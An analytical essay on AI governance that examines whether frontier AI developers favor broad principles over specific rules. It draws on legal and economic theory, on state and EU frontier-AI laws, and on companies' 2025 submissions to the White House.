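# Why Frontier AI Developers Favor Broad Principles over Specific Rules in Regulation

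## Principles, rules and the range between them

Frontier developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Since 2023, lawmakers in the European Union and several American states have written safety duties for these companies, and each time they have had to decide how specific to be. A legislature can state a goal, such as that models should be safe, and let the company decide how to meet it, or it can prescribe the means, such as a particular test or a deadline. Developers have often told governments that they prefer broad goals, arguing that the technology changes faster than statutes do. Critics suspect that developers prefer them because they are harder to enforce. However, positions differ between companies, and several moved toward binding requirements during 2026, so any explanation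 of the preference should first check whether developers hold it.

Part of the difficulty is that "flexible" regulation can mean a loosely worded duty, a duty without a penalty, or a duty whose details the company writes. A company may want one of these without the others.

### Two ways to write a duty

In law, a principle is a duty stated as a broad goal, such as "take reasonable care". Its content becomes clear only when someone applies it to a case. Legal scholars also call this a standard, which is easily confused with the technical standards that engineering bodies publish. A rule's content is fixed in advance, as in "report within 15 days". *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with driving. Drivers know beforehand what a speed limit of 70 miles per hour allows, and a speed camera can check whether they comply. If the law instead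 requires a reasonable speed, drivers must work out what is reasonable on that road, and an official decides afterwards whether they judged well.

Principles and rules differ in specificity, meaning how much of what a duty requires is settled before anyone has to comply. This difference is a matter of degree. Schuett and colleagues list, among their sample rules for AI, a duty to evaluate a system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. This is more specific than "AI systems should be safe and secure", but it leaves open which capabilities count as dangerous, how hard testers must try to find them, and what happens if they do.

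The same paper, written mostly by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, adds that specificity is a property of individual requirements, not of a whole body of law, and that it can change over time. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements for power plants and moved toward principles from the 1990s, after the requirements had proved burdensome without preventing major accidents. The paper expects frontier AI regulation to move the other way, from principles toward rules, as knowledge of the risks improves.

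### One duty at four levels

Suppose a legislature wants developers to find out, before release, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The wordings below are invented, but the lower three follow the range Schuett and colleagues describe for testing duties in general. "Red-teaming" means deliberately trying to draw harmful behavior out of a model.

| Level | Wording of the duty | What it leaves open |
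|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models must be safe. | Which dangers count, how safe is safe enough, and whether to test at all |
| 2 | Before release, the developer must use adequate methods to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. | Which methods are adequate, and which result should stop the release |
| 3 | Before release, the developer must carry out evaluations and red-teaming for help with biological weapons, involve independent experts, and take the results into account in deciding on release. | Which evaluations, how much effort, and how much weight the results carry |
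| 4 | Before release, an accredited laboratory must run Test B, version 2, on the model with its safeguards switched off. The developer may not release a model that answers more than 40 percent of the questions correctly. | Very little, apart from whether Test B measures the danger |

A developer's staff might question a model for two afternoons, notice nothing alarming and release it. At level 1, an outsider who objects has to show that the model is unsafe, which may be impossible until someone has misused it. At level 2, the dispute narrows to whether two afternoons were enough. At level 3, the developer is plainly in breach because it brought in no independent experts, but it could have complied by inviting two of them for the same two afternoons. At level 4, the developer is indisputably in breach because it has no laboratory certificate.

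That clarity depends on the test being a good one. Evaluators have to draw out what a model can do by giving it tools, rewording the prompts or training it further, and Schuett and colleagues point out that these techniques can raise measured performance considerably. The best technique also differs from model to model, and the developer's own staff usually know it best. A protocol written into law could therefore pass a model that a more skilled tester would fail. For this reason, Schuett and colleagues would keep testing duties abstract for now. They would make duties to report information to government quite specific, since officials already know roughly what to ask for and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. The same method thus puts two duties of the same company at different points on the range between principles and rules.

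### Process duties, thresholds and safety frameworks

The level 4 wording combines a procedure with a limit on the result. Without its second sentence, it would impose only a process duty, which is a duty to do or publish something regardless of the result. The developer would have to submit the model to Test B but could then release it at any score. The second sentence sets a safety threshold, the level of risk above which a developer may not train, use or release a model. Process duties and safety thresholds can each be vague or exact. A ban on releasing any model that poses "unreasonable risk" is a safety threshold written as a principle, while a duty to file a given form within 72 hours is a process duty written as a rule.

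Laws on frontier AI also contain compute and capability thresholds. A compute threshold, usually 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations in training, determines which models a law covers. A capability threshold marks the point at which a model can do something dangerous enough to call for extra safeguards. Neither is a limit on risk, because a developer can still lawfully release a model that crosses both.

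Capability thresholds come from developers' own safety frameworks for severe risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published one by mid-2024, and at a summit in Seoul that May, sixteen companies promised to adopt similar policies. According to Schuett and colleagues, a company typically uses its framework to describe the capabilities that would require more protection, promise to test for them, list the safeguards it would then add, and commit to pausing if it cannot put those safeguards in place. Only the commitment to pause works as a safety threshold, since the other parts are procedural.

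### The laws and what they share

Most of the argument since 2024 has been about a handful of texts. *Toward a Federal Framework*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares them.

- California SB 1047 would have put duties on developers, on the operators of large computing clusters and on auditors, and would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.
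- California SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and to report critical safety incidents. In California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written shortly before passage, the committee described it as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".
- New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, imposes a similar framework duty from January 1, 2027. Lawyers at the firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), single out its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, against 15 days in California.
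- Illinois SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026, resembles the other two state laws but, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain, is the first to make developers hire an independent auditor every year.
- The EU AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models describes in more detail how a company can do this.

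CSIS compared nine texts: these state measures, two pending bills from Michigan and Massachusetts, the safety chapter of the European code, the Seoul commitments, and a model law that Anthropic proposed. Under all nine, the developer adopts a safety framework, publishes it (often with redactions), assesses its models for dangerous capabilities, and takes steps to reduce the risks it finds. Nearly all also include security measures, such as protecting a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft.

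There is less agreement on scope. The American laws focus on catastrophe, which the Illinois and New York statutes define as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The European code also covers risks to fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation. Deadlines for reporting incidents vary too. The enacted Illinois law allows 72 hours, as New York's does, although CSIS, whose analysis stops in June 2026, lists Illinois among the states with a 15-day deadline.

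The shared measures are close to what the leading developers were already doing. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* finds that the major companies had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice. CSIS observes that bills that mirrored industry practice became law while more demanding ones failed, and that the same few companies commented on nearly every text. A company that supports one of these laws may therefore have to change little, which limits what its support can prove.

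### How specific, how binding, and who fills the gaps

The amendments to New York's RAISE Act made it more specific without setting how safe a model must be. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Hochul's memorandum, which faulted the original bill for imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments that met her concern brought the act closer to California's. The act now specifies which companies it covers, what their reports must contain and when those reports are due. It sets no level of risk that should stop a release, and each developer defines and assesses its own thresholds.

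Whether a duty is binding, or backed by a legal penalty, is separate from how specific it is, and Schuett and colleagues deliberately leave it out of their framework. The European code sets specific reporting deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death, but companies choose whether to sign it. The AI Act's duty to assess and mitigate risk is broad, but it is binding.

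The American state laws mix principles and rules in a less obvious way. The central clause of California's law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. In New York and Illinois, a developer that departs from its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. California's maximum is $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier version of SB 53, according to a California Legislature (2025) floor analysis. These laws make promises that began as voluntary legally binding, but each company chooses how detailed its promises are, so a developer that promises "appropriate safeguards" is bound to much less than one that names them.

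A developer can also change its promise, because New York and Illinois both allow it to revise its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Both laws require every framework to address ten topics, but a commitment to pause is not one of them.

Companies, regulators, courts and industry bodies can each supply details that the laws leave out. All three state laws have the company define capability thresholds. New York also authorizes a new office in its Department of Financial Services to write implementing regulations and to consider further reporting and publication requirements. New York and Illinois prohibit misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuse those made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances", and if the attorney general sues, a judge will have to decide what was reasonable. The state laws require each framework to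 address industry-consensus best practices, and in the European Union a company that follows a technical standard from an officially appointed body is legally presumed to have complied with the law.

Who interprets a requirement can matter more than how it is worded. What counts as "adequate methods", for example, depends on whether the developer's safety team has the final say or a regulator can overrule it. Schuett and colleagues favor leaving much of the detail to companies at first, because companies have most of the expertise. They also assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, so they pair broad principles with close oversight by regulators and outside experts. A company that cites their case for principles but opposes this oversight supports only part of their proposal.

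### Two kinds of audit

Outside audits differ in the same way as the duties they test. A procedural audit checks whether a company followed its own stated process, while a substantive audit checks whether the model or its safeguards are safe enough by some external measure. For example, a developer's framework might call for asking the model 20 in-house questions about biological weapons and permit release if it answers fewer than 90 percent correctly. A procedural auditor would confirm that staff asked the questions, recorded the score and obeyed the limit. A substantive auditor would ask whether 20 questions can detect the danger and why the limit is 90 percent.

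The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a procedural audit. From 2028, an auditor must report each year whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's framework and transparency duties, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The conditions are fairly strict: the auditor sees unredacted documents, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. But they don't give the auditor an external standard for judging safety. CSIS classifies the Illinois provision as mandatory third-party evaluation, a term it also uses for independent tests of the models themselves, but the statute mandates an audit of compliance and sets no minimum for independent testing.

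Even the procedural version has been hard to pass. A draft of SB 53 analyzed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection would have required yearly audits, starting in 2030, to check whether developers followed their own protocols. Legislators dropped the requirement before the final vote.

### Reading a company's preference

Nobody can observe a company's preference directly, and each kind of record is only partial evidence of it. Public comments give the company's stated reasons, but the company risks little by making them and words them for the officials who will read them. Lobbying disclosures show how much a company spent and on which bills, but seldom which clause it wanted changed. A company's own draft legislation is stronger evidence because it contains wording the company would accept, though perhaps in exchange for something else, such as preemption,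 the displacement of state law by federal law. A position on a live bill reflects a choice between that text and the likely alternative, and some endorsements come only after the company has won amendments. The record of past commitments shows how a company behaved once a promise became burdensome. Economic theory and the history of other industries can explain why a developer might want vague law and what vague law tends to do, but they cannot establish that a particular developer wants it.

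## What theory says a company gains and loses from vague law

Economists and legal scholars studied vague law long before anyone regulated AI. In their models, a company can gain or lose from vague law, depending on the size of the penalty, how careful the company already is, and who decides what the law requires.

### The cost of writing law and the cost of using it

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) sets out the standard economic account, in which rules and principles differ in when someone works out what the law requires in a given situation. With a rule, lawmakers do this before anyone acts. With a principle, companies do it when they decide how to behave, and a regulator or court does it again when judging what they did. Rules therefore take more work to write, and principles take more work each time someone applies them. Which takes less work overall depends largely on how often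 the question comes up.

As an invented example, suppose a government spends $10 million developing a rule with an exact test for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and each use of the test costs $0.1 million. A principle requiring "adequate methods" costs only $1 million to write, but each use costs $2 million in expert advice, negotiation and litigation. After four uses, the rule has cost $10.4 million and the principle $9 million. The rule becomes cheaper at the fifth use, when the totals are $10.5 million and $11 million. After fifteen uses, the rule has cost $11.5 million and the principle $31 million.

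This assumes that the rule stays useful. If new testing techniques make it obsolete every year, and regulators apply it three times a year, the government has to write it five times in five years. The rule then costs $51.5 million, while the principle, which needs no rewriting, still costs $31 million. On these figures, an annually rewritten rule costs less than the principle over five years only if regulators use it at least six times a year.

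Companies can themselves force officials to rewrite a specific rule by finding ways around it. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *can we rely on law*, gives the example of American export controls, which define restricted chips partly by a processing score of 4,800 or more. A threshold like this gives manufacturers a reason to look for workarounds, and officials have to amend the text after each one. Rules can also go out of date as the technology changes. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the legal research institute LawAI, describes one case. European lawmakers first drafted the AI Act for systems with a specific purpose, and added a section on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They did not adapt the definition of a "serious incident", so frontier developers must report incidents under a definition that still refers only to systems.

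Kaplow's reasoning gives some support to the split that Schuett and colleagues propose, with principles for testing and rules for reporting, because a reporting deadline or form can last for years. But his analysis adds up everyone's costs, and a company cares mainly about its own. Taxpayers pay for most of the drafting, while companies pay much of the cost of applying a principle. In the example, a company that bore the whole cost of fifteen applications would spend $30 million under the principle and $1.5 million under the rule. If only legal expenses mattered, developers should ask governments for rules. A developer that prefers principles must expect to save on something else, such as the cost of obeying a bad rule or the cost of being caught.

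### What a breach is likely to cost

A simple formula gives the expected penalty for breaking a duty:

Expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of proving the breach × fine

Vague wording mainly makes a breach harder to prove. Suppose a company skimps on testing and regulators have a 50 percent chance of noticing. If they notice, they have a 20 percent chance of proving a breach when the law requires "adequate methods" and a 90 percent chance when it requires an exact protocol.

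| | Fine of $1 million | Fine of $100 million | Fine of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague duty | $0.1 million | $10 million | $50 million |
| Precise duty | $0.45 million | $45 million | $225 million |

If proper testing costs $20 million, a company that cares only about money will skip it when the fine is $1 million and do it when the fine is $500 million, whether the law is vague or precise. The wording changes its decision only in the middle column. With the smallest fine, vague wording saves the company $350,000, which would hardly pay for a lobbying campaign. The size of the fine matters much more than the wording. A vague duty with a $500 million fine carries an expected penalty over a hundred times that of a precise duty with a $1 million fine. A proven breach may also cost a company customers or government contracts, and for a large developer those losses could easily exceed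 the fine.

A company that does test properly could still be fined under the vague duty, because a court might decide that its methods were inadequate. If regulators open a case half the time and wrongly win 5 percent of those cases, a $500 million fine costs the company $12.5 million on average. Under the precise duty, it can show that it followed the protocol, so it expects to pay nothing. Careful companies therefore have a reason to want precise law, and that reason grows stronger as the fine increases.

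### Why uncertainty can make companies too careful

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, showed that vague law can make companies more careful. They modeled a company that chooses how much risk to impose on others before it knows where a court will set the legal limit. If the court later decides that the company exceeded the limit, the company pays for all the harm.

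Let *x* be the level of risk, *B(x)* the company's benefit from it, *L(x)* the expected harm to others, and *F(x)* the chance that *x* turns out to be over the limit. The company's expected payoff is *B(x) − F(x)L(x)*. For society, the best level of risk is the point where one more unit would bring the company exactly as much as it costs everyone else. At that point, taking slightly more risk changes the company's payoff by

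[1 − *F(x)*] × *L′(x)* − *F′(x)* × *L(x)*

where *L′* and *F′* are the increases in harm and in the chance of liability from one more unit of risk. The first part of the expression is positive because the company may escape liability, and so expects to pay for only part of the extra harm. This tempts it to take too much risk. The second part works against the temptation, because extra risk also makes it more likely that the company will have to pay for everything.

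Suppose that one further safety measure would cost a developer $10 million and reduce expected harm by $10 million, from a total of $100 million. The developer has a 60 percent chance of liability, so the measure saves it $6 million in expected damages. If the measure also lowers the chance of liability by five percentage points, the developer saves about $5 million more. The total saving of about $11 million exceeds the cost, so the developer will be more careful than is best for society. If the measure lowers the chance by only two points, the developer saves about $8 million in total and will not be careful enough. Calfee and Craswell also found that a court that is equally likely to be too strict or too lenient can still push companies toward too much or too little care.

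If the fine is instead fixed at $1 million, a measure that lowers the chance of punishment by five percentage points saves the developer $50,000 on average, too little to justify spending $10 million. In Calfee and Craswell's model, the right fixed fine equals the extra harm divided by the extra chance of punishment, which is $200 million here. The caps in the state AI laws are far lower, so those fines are unlikely to make a large developer too careful.

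In *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov predict that large, well-advised corporations will lobby agencies to clarify vague standards, and will even accept less favorable rules if the rules are clear. They argue that greater uncertainty directly raises the chance that a regulator will disapprove of what a company has done, and that the company can do little to offset this by adjusting its behavior. In their 2017 summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they make the harm to companies conditional on targeted enforcement, in which worse violations are more likely to lead to a case. The law review article *Probabilistic Compliance* likewise finds that less uncertainty tends to improve compliance and increase private gains.

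Under these models, a developer's preference for vague duties seems odd. The developer may expect little enforcement or fines too small to worry about. It may also expect to decide for itself what the duty means, in which case the law is uncertain only for others.

### When principles turn into rules

*Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) is mainly about who interprets a principle and how strictly. Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, drew mostly on British financial regulation and identified seven paradoxes.

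A regulator may apply a general principle through a specific internal rule of thumb, so that companies face a detailed rule they cannot read. Plain language helps managers understand the purpose of a duty, but if officials then explain it in many speeches and guidance notes, companies may be unsure what it requires. Companies that are free to choose their own methods often choose cautious and similar ones, partly because the same few consultants advise them. Principles may therefore produce less variety than their supporters hope.

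Other paradoxes arise inside the company. Principles give compliance staff more responsibility, which strengthens a good department but overwhelms a weak one. Principles also encourage a company to consider what is right, but the company must still judge how a regulator will interpret its duty. Once staff treat that uncertainty as a risk to manage, they may come to see breaking the law as one of their options. Black's last paradox is that principles can build trust between companies and regulators but don't work unless some trust already exists.

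The enforcement paradox bears most directly on what developers want. Principles need enforcement to be credible, but if a regulator punishes every mistake, companies will demand detailed rules so that they know where the boundaries are. How much they favor principles should therefore depend on how strict they expect enforcement to be. A determined regulator can use a principle to punish conduct that no specific rule covers, as Britain's financial regulator did when it fined Citigroup over a bond-trading strategy. A hesitant one may struggle, because a company can dispute what "a safe system of work" requires more easily than it can dispute a rule that fixes the size of a fire door.

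Black also argues that legal certainty comes from an understanding shared by the company, the regulator and whoever settles their disputes. Precise wording doesn't guarantee certainty, because beyond some point more detail creates more gaps and inconsistencies. So a developer that asks for "clarity" may want either an exact rule or informal guidance from officials who interpret the law as it does.

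### The case for starting with principles

Black distinguishes between rulebooks that merely contain principles and regimes in which regulators also discuss, supervise and enforce them. Schuett and colleagues want the second kind for frontier AI. They would start with duties such as reducing risks "to an acceptable level" and give regulators the power to investigate companies and correct their practices. A developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough to release. Some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. Independent parties would test models and check whether companies had followed their policies, and governments would urgently build their own expertise. Rules would replace more of the principles as good practices emerged.

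The argument depends on seven assumptions, lettered A to G, and Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be better if any assumption is wrong. They wrote in 2024, so later developments provide a partial test of the assumptions.

Assumption A, that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, still looks right, and it favors law that can adapt. Europe's legal definition of an incident, for example, did not fit the next generation of technology. The behavior of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, is another source of change, and LawAI has joined CSIS to discuss recent failures to contain them.

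Assumption B is that many safety practices are immature, so lawmakers don't yet know which ones to require. This has become less plausible for procedures since 2024, because by 2026 the main laws and proposals shared a core of required procedures and lawmakers had no difficulty writing exact reporting deadlines. The assumption has held up better for measuring safety. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that a model's score on a safety test does not show how it will behave after release, and that lawmakers are wrong to treat such tests like crash tests for cars. If so, a legal pass mark would give false assurance.

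Assumption C is that frontier developers are best placed to invent better safety practices. They employ many of the leading researchers, pay more than universities, and can give their staff full access to their models. OpenAI, for example, developed the technique of training models on human judgments of their answers. Principles let companies keep improving such methods, while a rule that prescribes one method gives them little reason to look for another. But the developers' advantage comes partly from their access to the models, and governments can make access easier for others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for rigorous outside assessment, cites work on whether testers who bypass a model's safeguards might break American anti-hacking law, and on a legal safe harbor to protect them. Assumption C would be weaker if outsiders could test models freely.

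Assumption D, that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, is the reason for the close oversight. Competition encourages developers to spend too little on safety, and other people would bear much of the harm. Schuett and colleagues are unsure whether this favors rules or principles, since a company that cannot be trusted with a principle may also exploit loopholes in a rule. Events have given little reason to drop the assumption. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how companies and governments have used the AI race to justify dismantling oversight. Several developers accepted binding duties in 2026, but a company can do that out of self-interest if the duties also bind its competitors.

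Assumptions E and F are about regulators. E is that they lack expertise and information, which is slowly becoming less true. Officials should know more than they did in 2024 because of incident reports under the three state laws, and New York is creating an office that can write regulations. Germany is setting up an AI security institute, but LawAI reports that its mandate, finances and location are unsettled and that it will not be a regulatory authority.

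F holds that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. Much of the case for principles depends on this claim, which remains almost untested. None of the three state laws requires an official to decide whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, and the Illinois auditors will check only compliance. *Beyond Benchmarks* is also a problem for F. If test results are a poor guide to real-world safety, officials lack the same evidence whether they are reviewing a safety case or drafting a rule.

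Finally, assumption G is that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty because they are few, large and rich. This is more plausible now because the leading companies have grown since 2024. But developers that can cope with uncertainty don't necessarily want it, and Baker and Raskolnikov expect even the largest corporations to give something up for clearer law. Smaller developers may be unable to cope with uncertainty.

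### Four explanations and how to test them

The most charitable explanation is that developers sincerely expect specific rules to go out of date. People in the industry made this argument before there were any frontier AI laws. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield warned that public regulation moves much more slowly than AI. They proposed that governments set goals and license private regulators to pursue them, rather than let companies regulate themselves, which would leave most of the power with "commercial entities with a conflict of interest". If adaptability is the real motive, a developer should want flexibility mainly where knowledge is changing, as in testing. It should accept exact reporting deadlines and support an outside body that can update requirements quickly.

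A less charitable explanation is that developers favor vague duties because such duties are harder to enforce. A developer with this motive should oppose anything that raises the expected penalty, including audits that make detection more likely, precise wording that makes violations easier to prove, and larger fines. It should object little to precise duties with trivial fines. Its arguments may also be evidence of its motive. The claim that regulation will lose the race with China is a reason to oppose any effective oversight, even if it is flexible, whereas the concern that tests will become outdated is a reason to oppose only rigid rules.

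A company may oppose large fines because it hopes to escape enforcement, but a careful company may also oppose them because it fears that a court will punish it unfairly under a vague duty. One way to tell which motive a developer has is to offer a safe harbor, a guarantee that any company that takes certain demanding steps will be treated as having complied. A developer that fears unfair punishment should welcome the offer and may accept a larger fine in return, while one that hopes to escape enforcement should refuse.

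A third possibility is that developers want to control the content of the law. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines privacy technologies, evaluation frameworks and alignment techniques as "mechanisms of legal influence". Companies present these as answers to public concerns, but the paper argues that they also help companies ward off regulatory oversight. The same could be true of safety frameworks. A developer that has already published one can tell lawmakers that a solution exists and that the law need only refer to it. Developers don't necessarily write frameworks for that purpose, since a framework can reduce risk and still be useful in lobbying. But this explanation makes the distinctive prediction that a developer will accept binding duties, and even substantial fines, as long as it writes the standard it has to meet. For the same reason, it should accept procedural audits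 but oppose substantive audits and safety thresholds set by an agency.

The last explanation is that vague law gives large companies an advantage over smaller rivals. Interpreting a vague duty takes lawyers and safety specialists, who cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. An expense of $2 million is 0.02 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, and 20 percent for one that earns $10 million. A large developer might therefore accept a burdensome law because it hurts competitors more. Exact rules can have the same effect if they are expensive to follow, so this motive explains support for costly regulation better than it explains a preference for principles.

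A developer may want a law to cover its competitors for reasons other than gaining an advantage over startups. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator that sets minimum safety standards for companies that create general-purpose AI and for those that adapt it to particular uses. In the model, suitable standards for both groups can leave all of them better off, because each can invest in safety knowing that the other must do so too. Weak standards that cover only the adapters can produce worse results than no regulation. A developer that wants this mutual commitment needs the law to cover its partners and close competitors, but unlike one seeking an advantage over startups, it has little reason to oppose an exemption for small ones.

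A company can have several of these motives at once, and its safety researchers and lobbyists may have different ones. Even so, the explanations predict different responses to particular proposals.

| Proposal | Adaptability | Weaker enforcement | Control over content | Advantage over smaller rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agency may update testing requirements every year | Support | Oppose | Oppose | Support if small developers are covered |
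| Auditors judge whether safeguards are adequate | Accept if they can update their methods | Oppose | Oppose | Accept if small developers must pay too |
| Missing an exact reporting deadline brings a very large fine | Accept | Oppose | Accept | Accept |
| Small developers are exempt | Accept | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Oppose |
| Preemption removes state duties and puts no federal duties in their place | No reason to seek it | Support | Prefer a federal law based on companies' own frameworks | Oppose |

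## Public comments to government

Public comments give developers regular opportunities to ask for adaptable law, lenient enforcement, control over the content of the rules or an advantage over rivals. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, American agencies generally publish a proposed regulation, invite written comments from anyone, and must consider those comments before issuing the final version. Agencies can also issue a request for information, usually before drafting a regulation, to ask the public what they should do. They do not have to give a reasoned response to those comments.

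The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued two such requests in 2025. In February, OSTP (2025) asked what to include in an AI Action Plan, which President Trump had ordered to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. Replies were due by March 15. In September, OSTP (2025) asked which regulations to reform to promote AI innovation and adoption, with replies due by October 27.

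Commenting costs a large company very little, and it sometimes influences the final regulation. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research. Early studies found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence, but later studies with more data found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, did affect final regulations. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. However, a study of 854 federal regulations found that in about two-thirds of the cases where agencies referred to comments, they did not change the binding text. Agencies often discuss comments they reject, partly to build a record that will stand up in court.

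Companies also have a reason to answer a request for information because officials may borrow their wording. OpenAI and Google both said in their March submissions that the government could reuse them without attribution. After the plan came out, Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the recommendations reflected its own submission. That does not prove Anthropic influenced the plan, since other companies had also asked for more energy, faster permits and wider government use of AI.

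### What developers asked for in March 2025

Of the major developers, Google came closest to arguing for broad principles over specific rules. It wrote in its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) that setting technical standards could be preferable to "defining specific terms or thresholds" in legislation, since standards keep up better with the state of the art. But a technical standard can be as exact as any statute, so Google's argument is more about who writes the details than about how many there should be. Companies usually help write such standards. The one Google recommended by name, ISO 42001, covers how an organization manages its AI work, and a company can meet it without showing that any particular model is safe.

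Google wanted the Commerce Department to create voluntary evaluations for frontier models and Congress to preempt state laws on them. It opposed "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of underlying models and disclosure requirements broad enough to reveal trade secrets. It preferred model cards and technical reports, which developers already published. It also wanted the United States and its allies to agree on risk thresholds for frontier models, but it proposed no thresholds and did not ask for them to be binding.

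OpenAI (2025) proposed that companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", letting officials learn about their models' risks and capabilities. In return, the companies would receive classified threat intelligence, an easier path to government contracts, and protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on frontier model security. OpenAI complained of a "patchwork" of 781 state bills and gave California's SB 1047 as an example of what Congress should preempt, although Governor Newsom had vetoed that bill six months earlier.

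Concern about outdated rules cannot explain why OpenAI's proposal would remove state duties without replacing them with federal ones. One of the central duties in SB 1047, to take reasonable care, was itself a principle. OpenAI's stated reasons were that complying with many state laws is burdensome and that states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. The burden of complying with fifty laws is a reason to have one national law, but not to make that law voluntary.

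OpenAI's proposal is more consistent with a desire for weaker enforcement than with a desire for adaptable rules. It does not fit the idea that large developers want to burden smaller rivals, because OpenAI wanted the relief to extend to "AI companies of all sizes". OpenAI also described a more demanding arrangement, in which developers are free to innovate in exchange for following "clear, common-sense technical standards" and "being held accountable when they don't", but it did not explain who would hold them accountable, or how.

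Anthropic (2025) was the most open to a binding duty. It wrote that if there is evidence that AI systems pose critical national security risks, developers "should be required to test their systems for these risks". It wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to develop the tests with the intelligence agencies and developers. It did not make this proposal conditional on relief from state law.

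Even so, Anthropic was proposing a future process duty, arguing that the government first had to build the capacity to gather and weigh the evidence. Anthropic already had some relevant evidence. In the same submission, it reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had shown "concerning improvements" in its ability to support aspects of biological weapons development. Yet it did not ask for an immediate requirement or propose a safety threshold. To improve security at AI companies, it recommended incentives through government purchasing rather than a general mandate.

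Meyer (2025) noted in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation and how best* that two days after the deadline, Meta, unlike its peers, had not publicized its proposals. The government published all the responses in April, and *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), quotes from both Meta's and Microsoft's. Meta asked for federal preemption to avoid an "unworkable regulatory environment" created by differing state laws. Microsoft put more emphasis on public trust as a condition for adoption. It favored sector-specific regulation based on existing law and supported NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to identifying and managing risks.

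The Harvard paper's quotations need some caution, since it quotes Anthropic as warning that the theft of one frontier model could "collapse the export control regime", when Anthropic wrote that it could "significantly harm" the regime. Still, the paper's account of Meta agrees with PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI*, which also reports Meta's complaint that fragmented state rules raise compliance costs.

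Most of these requests concern whether duties should be binding and which government should impose them. Only Google directly compared technical standards with specific terms in law. The March submissions are therefore good evidence that several developers wanted fewer binding duties, but much weaker evidence that they wanted the remaining duties to be broad.

### Where the same companies wanted precision

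Every one of these companies also asked for something definite.

| Company | Where it wanted flexibility or relief | Where it wanted something definite |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Technical standards in place of legal thresholds, voluntary evaluations, preemption | Liability divided according to who controls each step, and mandatory open data standards for government cloud services |
| OpenAI | Voluntary partnership, preemption, liability protection | Fixed criteria for approving AI tools for government use, and three tiers of countries for export controls |
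| Anthropic | Required testing only after evidence of critical national security risk | Controls on a named chip, a lower limit on unreviewed chip orders, and 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027 |
| Meta | Preemption and lighter regulation | No export controls on openly released model weights |
| Microsoft | Voluntary risk management under existing law | Laws aimed at deepfakes |

OpenAI's most specific request concerned FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal agencies. Approval took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for a commercial review, and OpenAI wanted a faster path based on set criteria. It suggested that a supplier could qualify if it was incorporated in the United States, held certain security clearances and certifications, and had addressed every problem found in a recent attempt by outside testers to break into its systems. The criteria could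 also require the supplier's model to rank in the top 20 on a recognized evaluation such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects.

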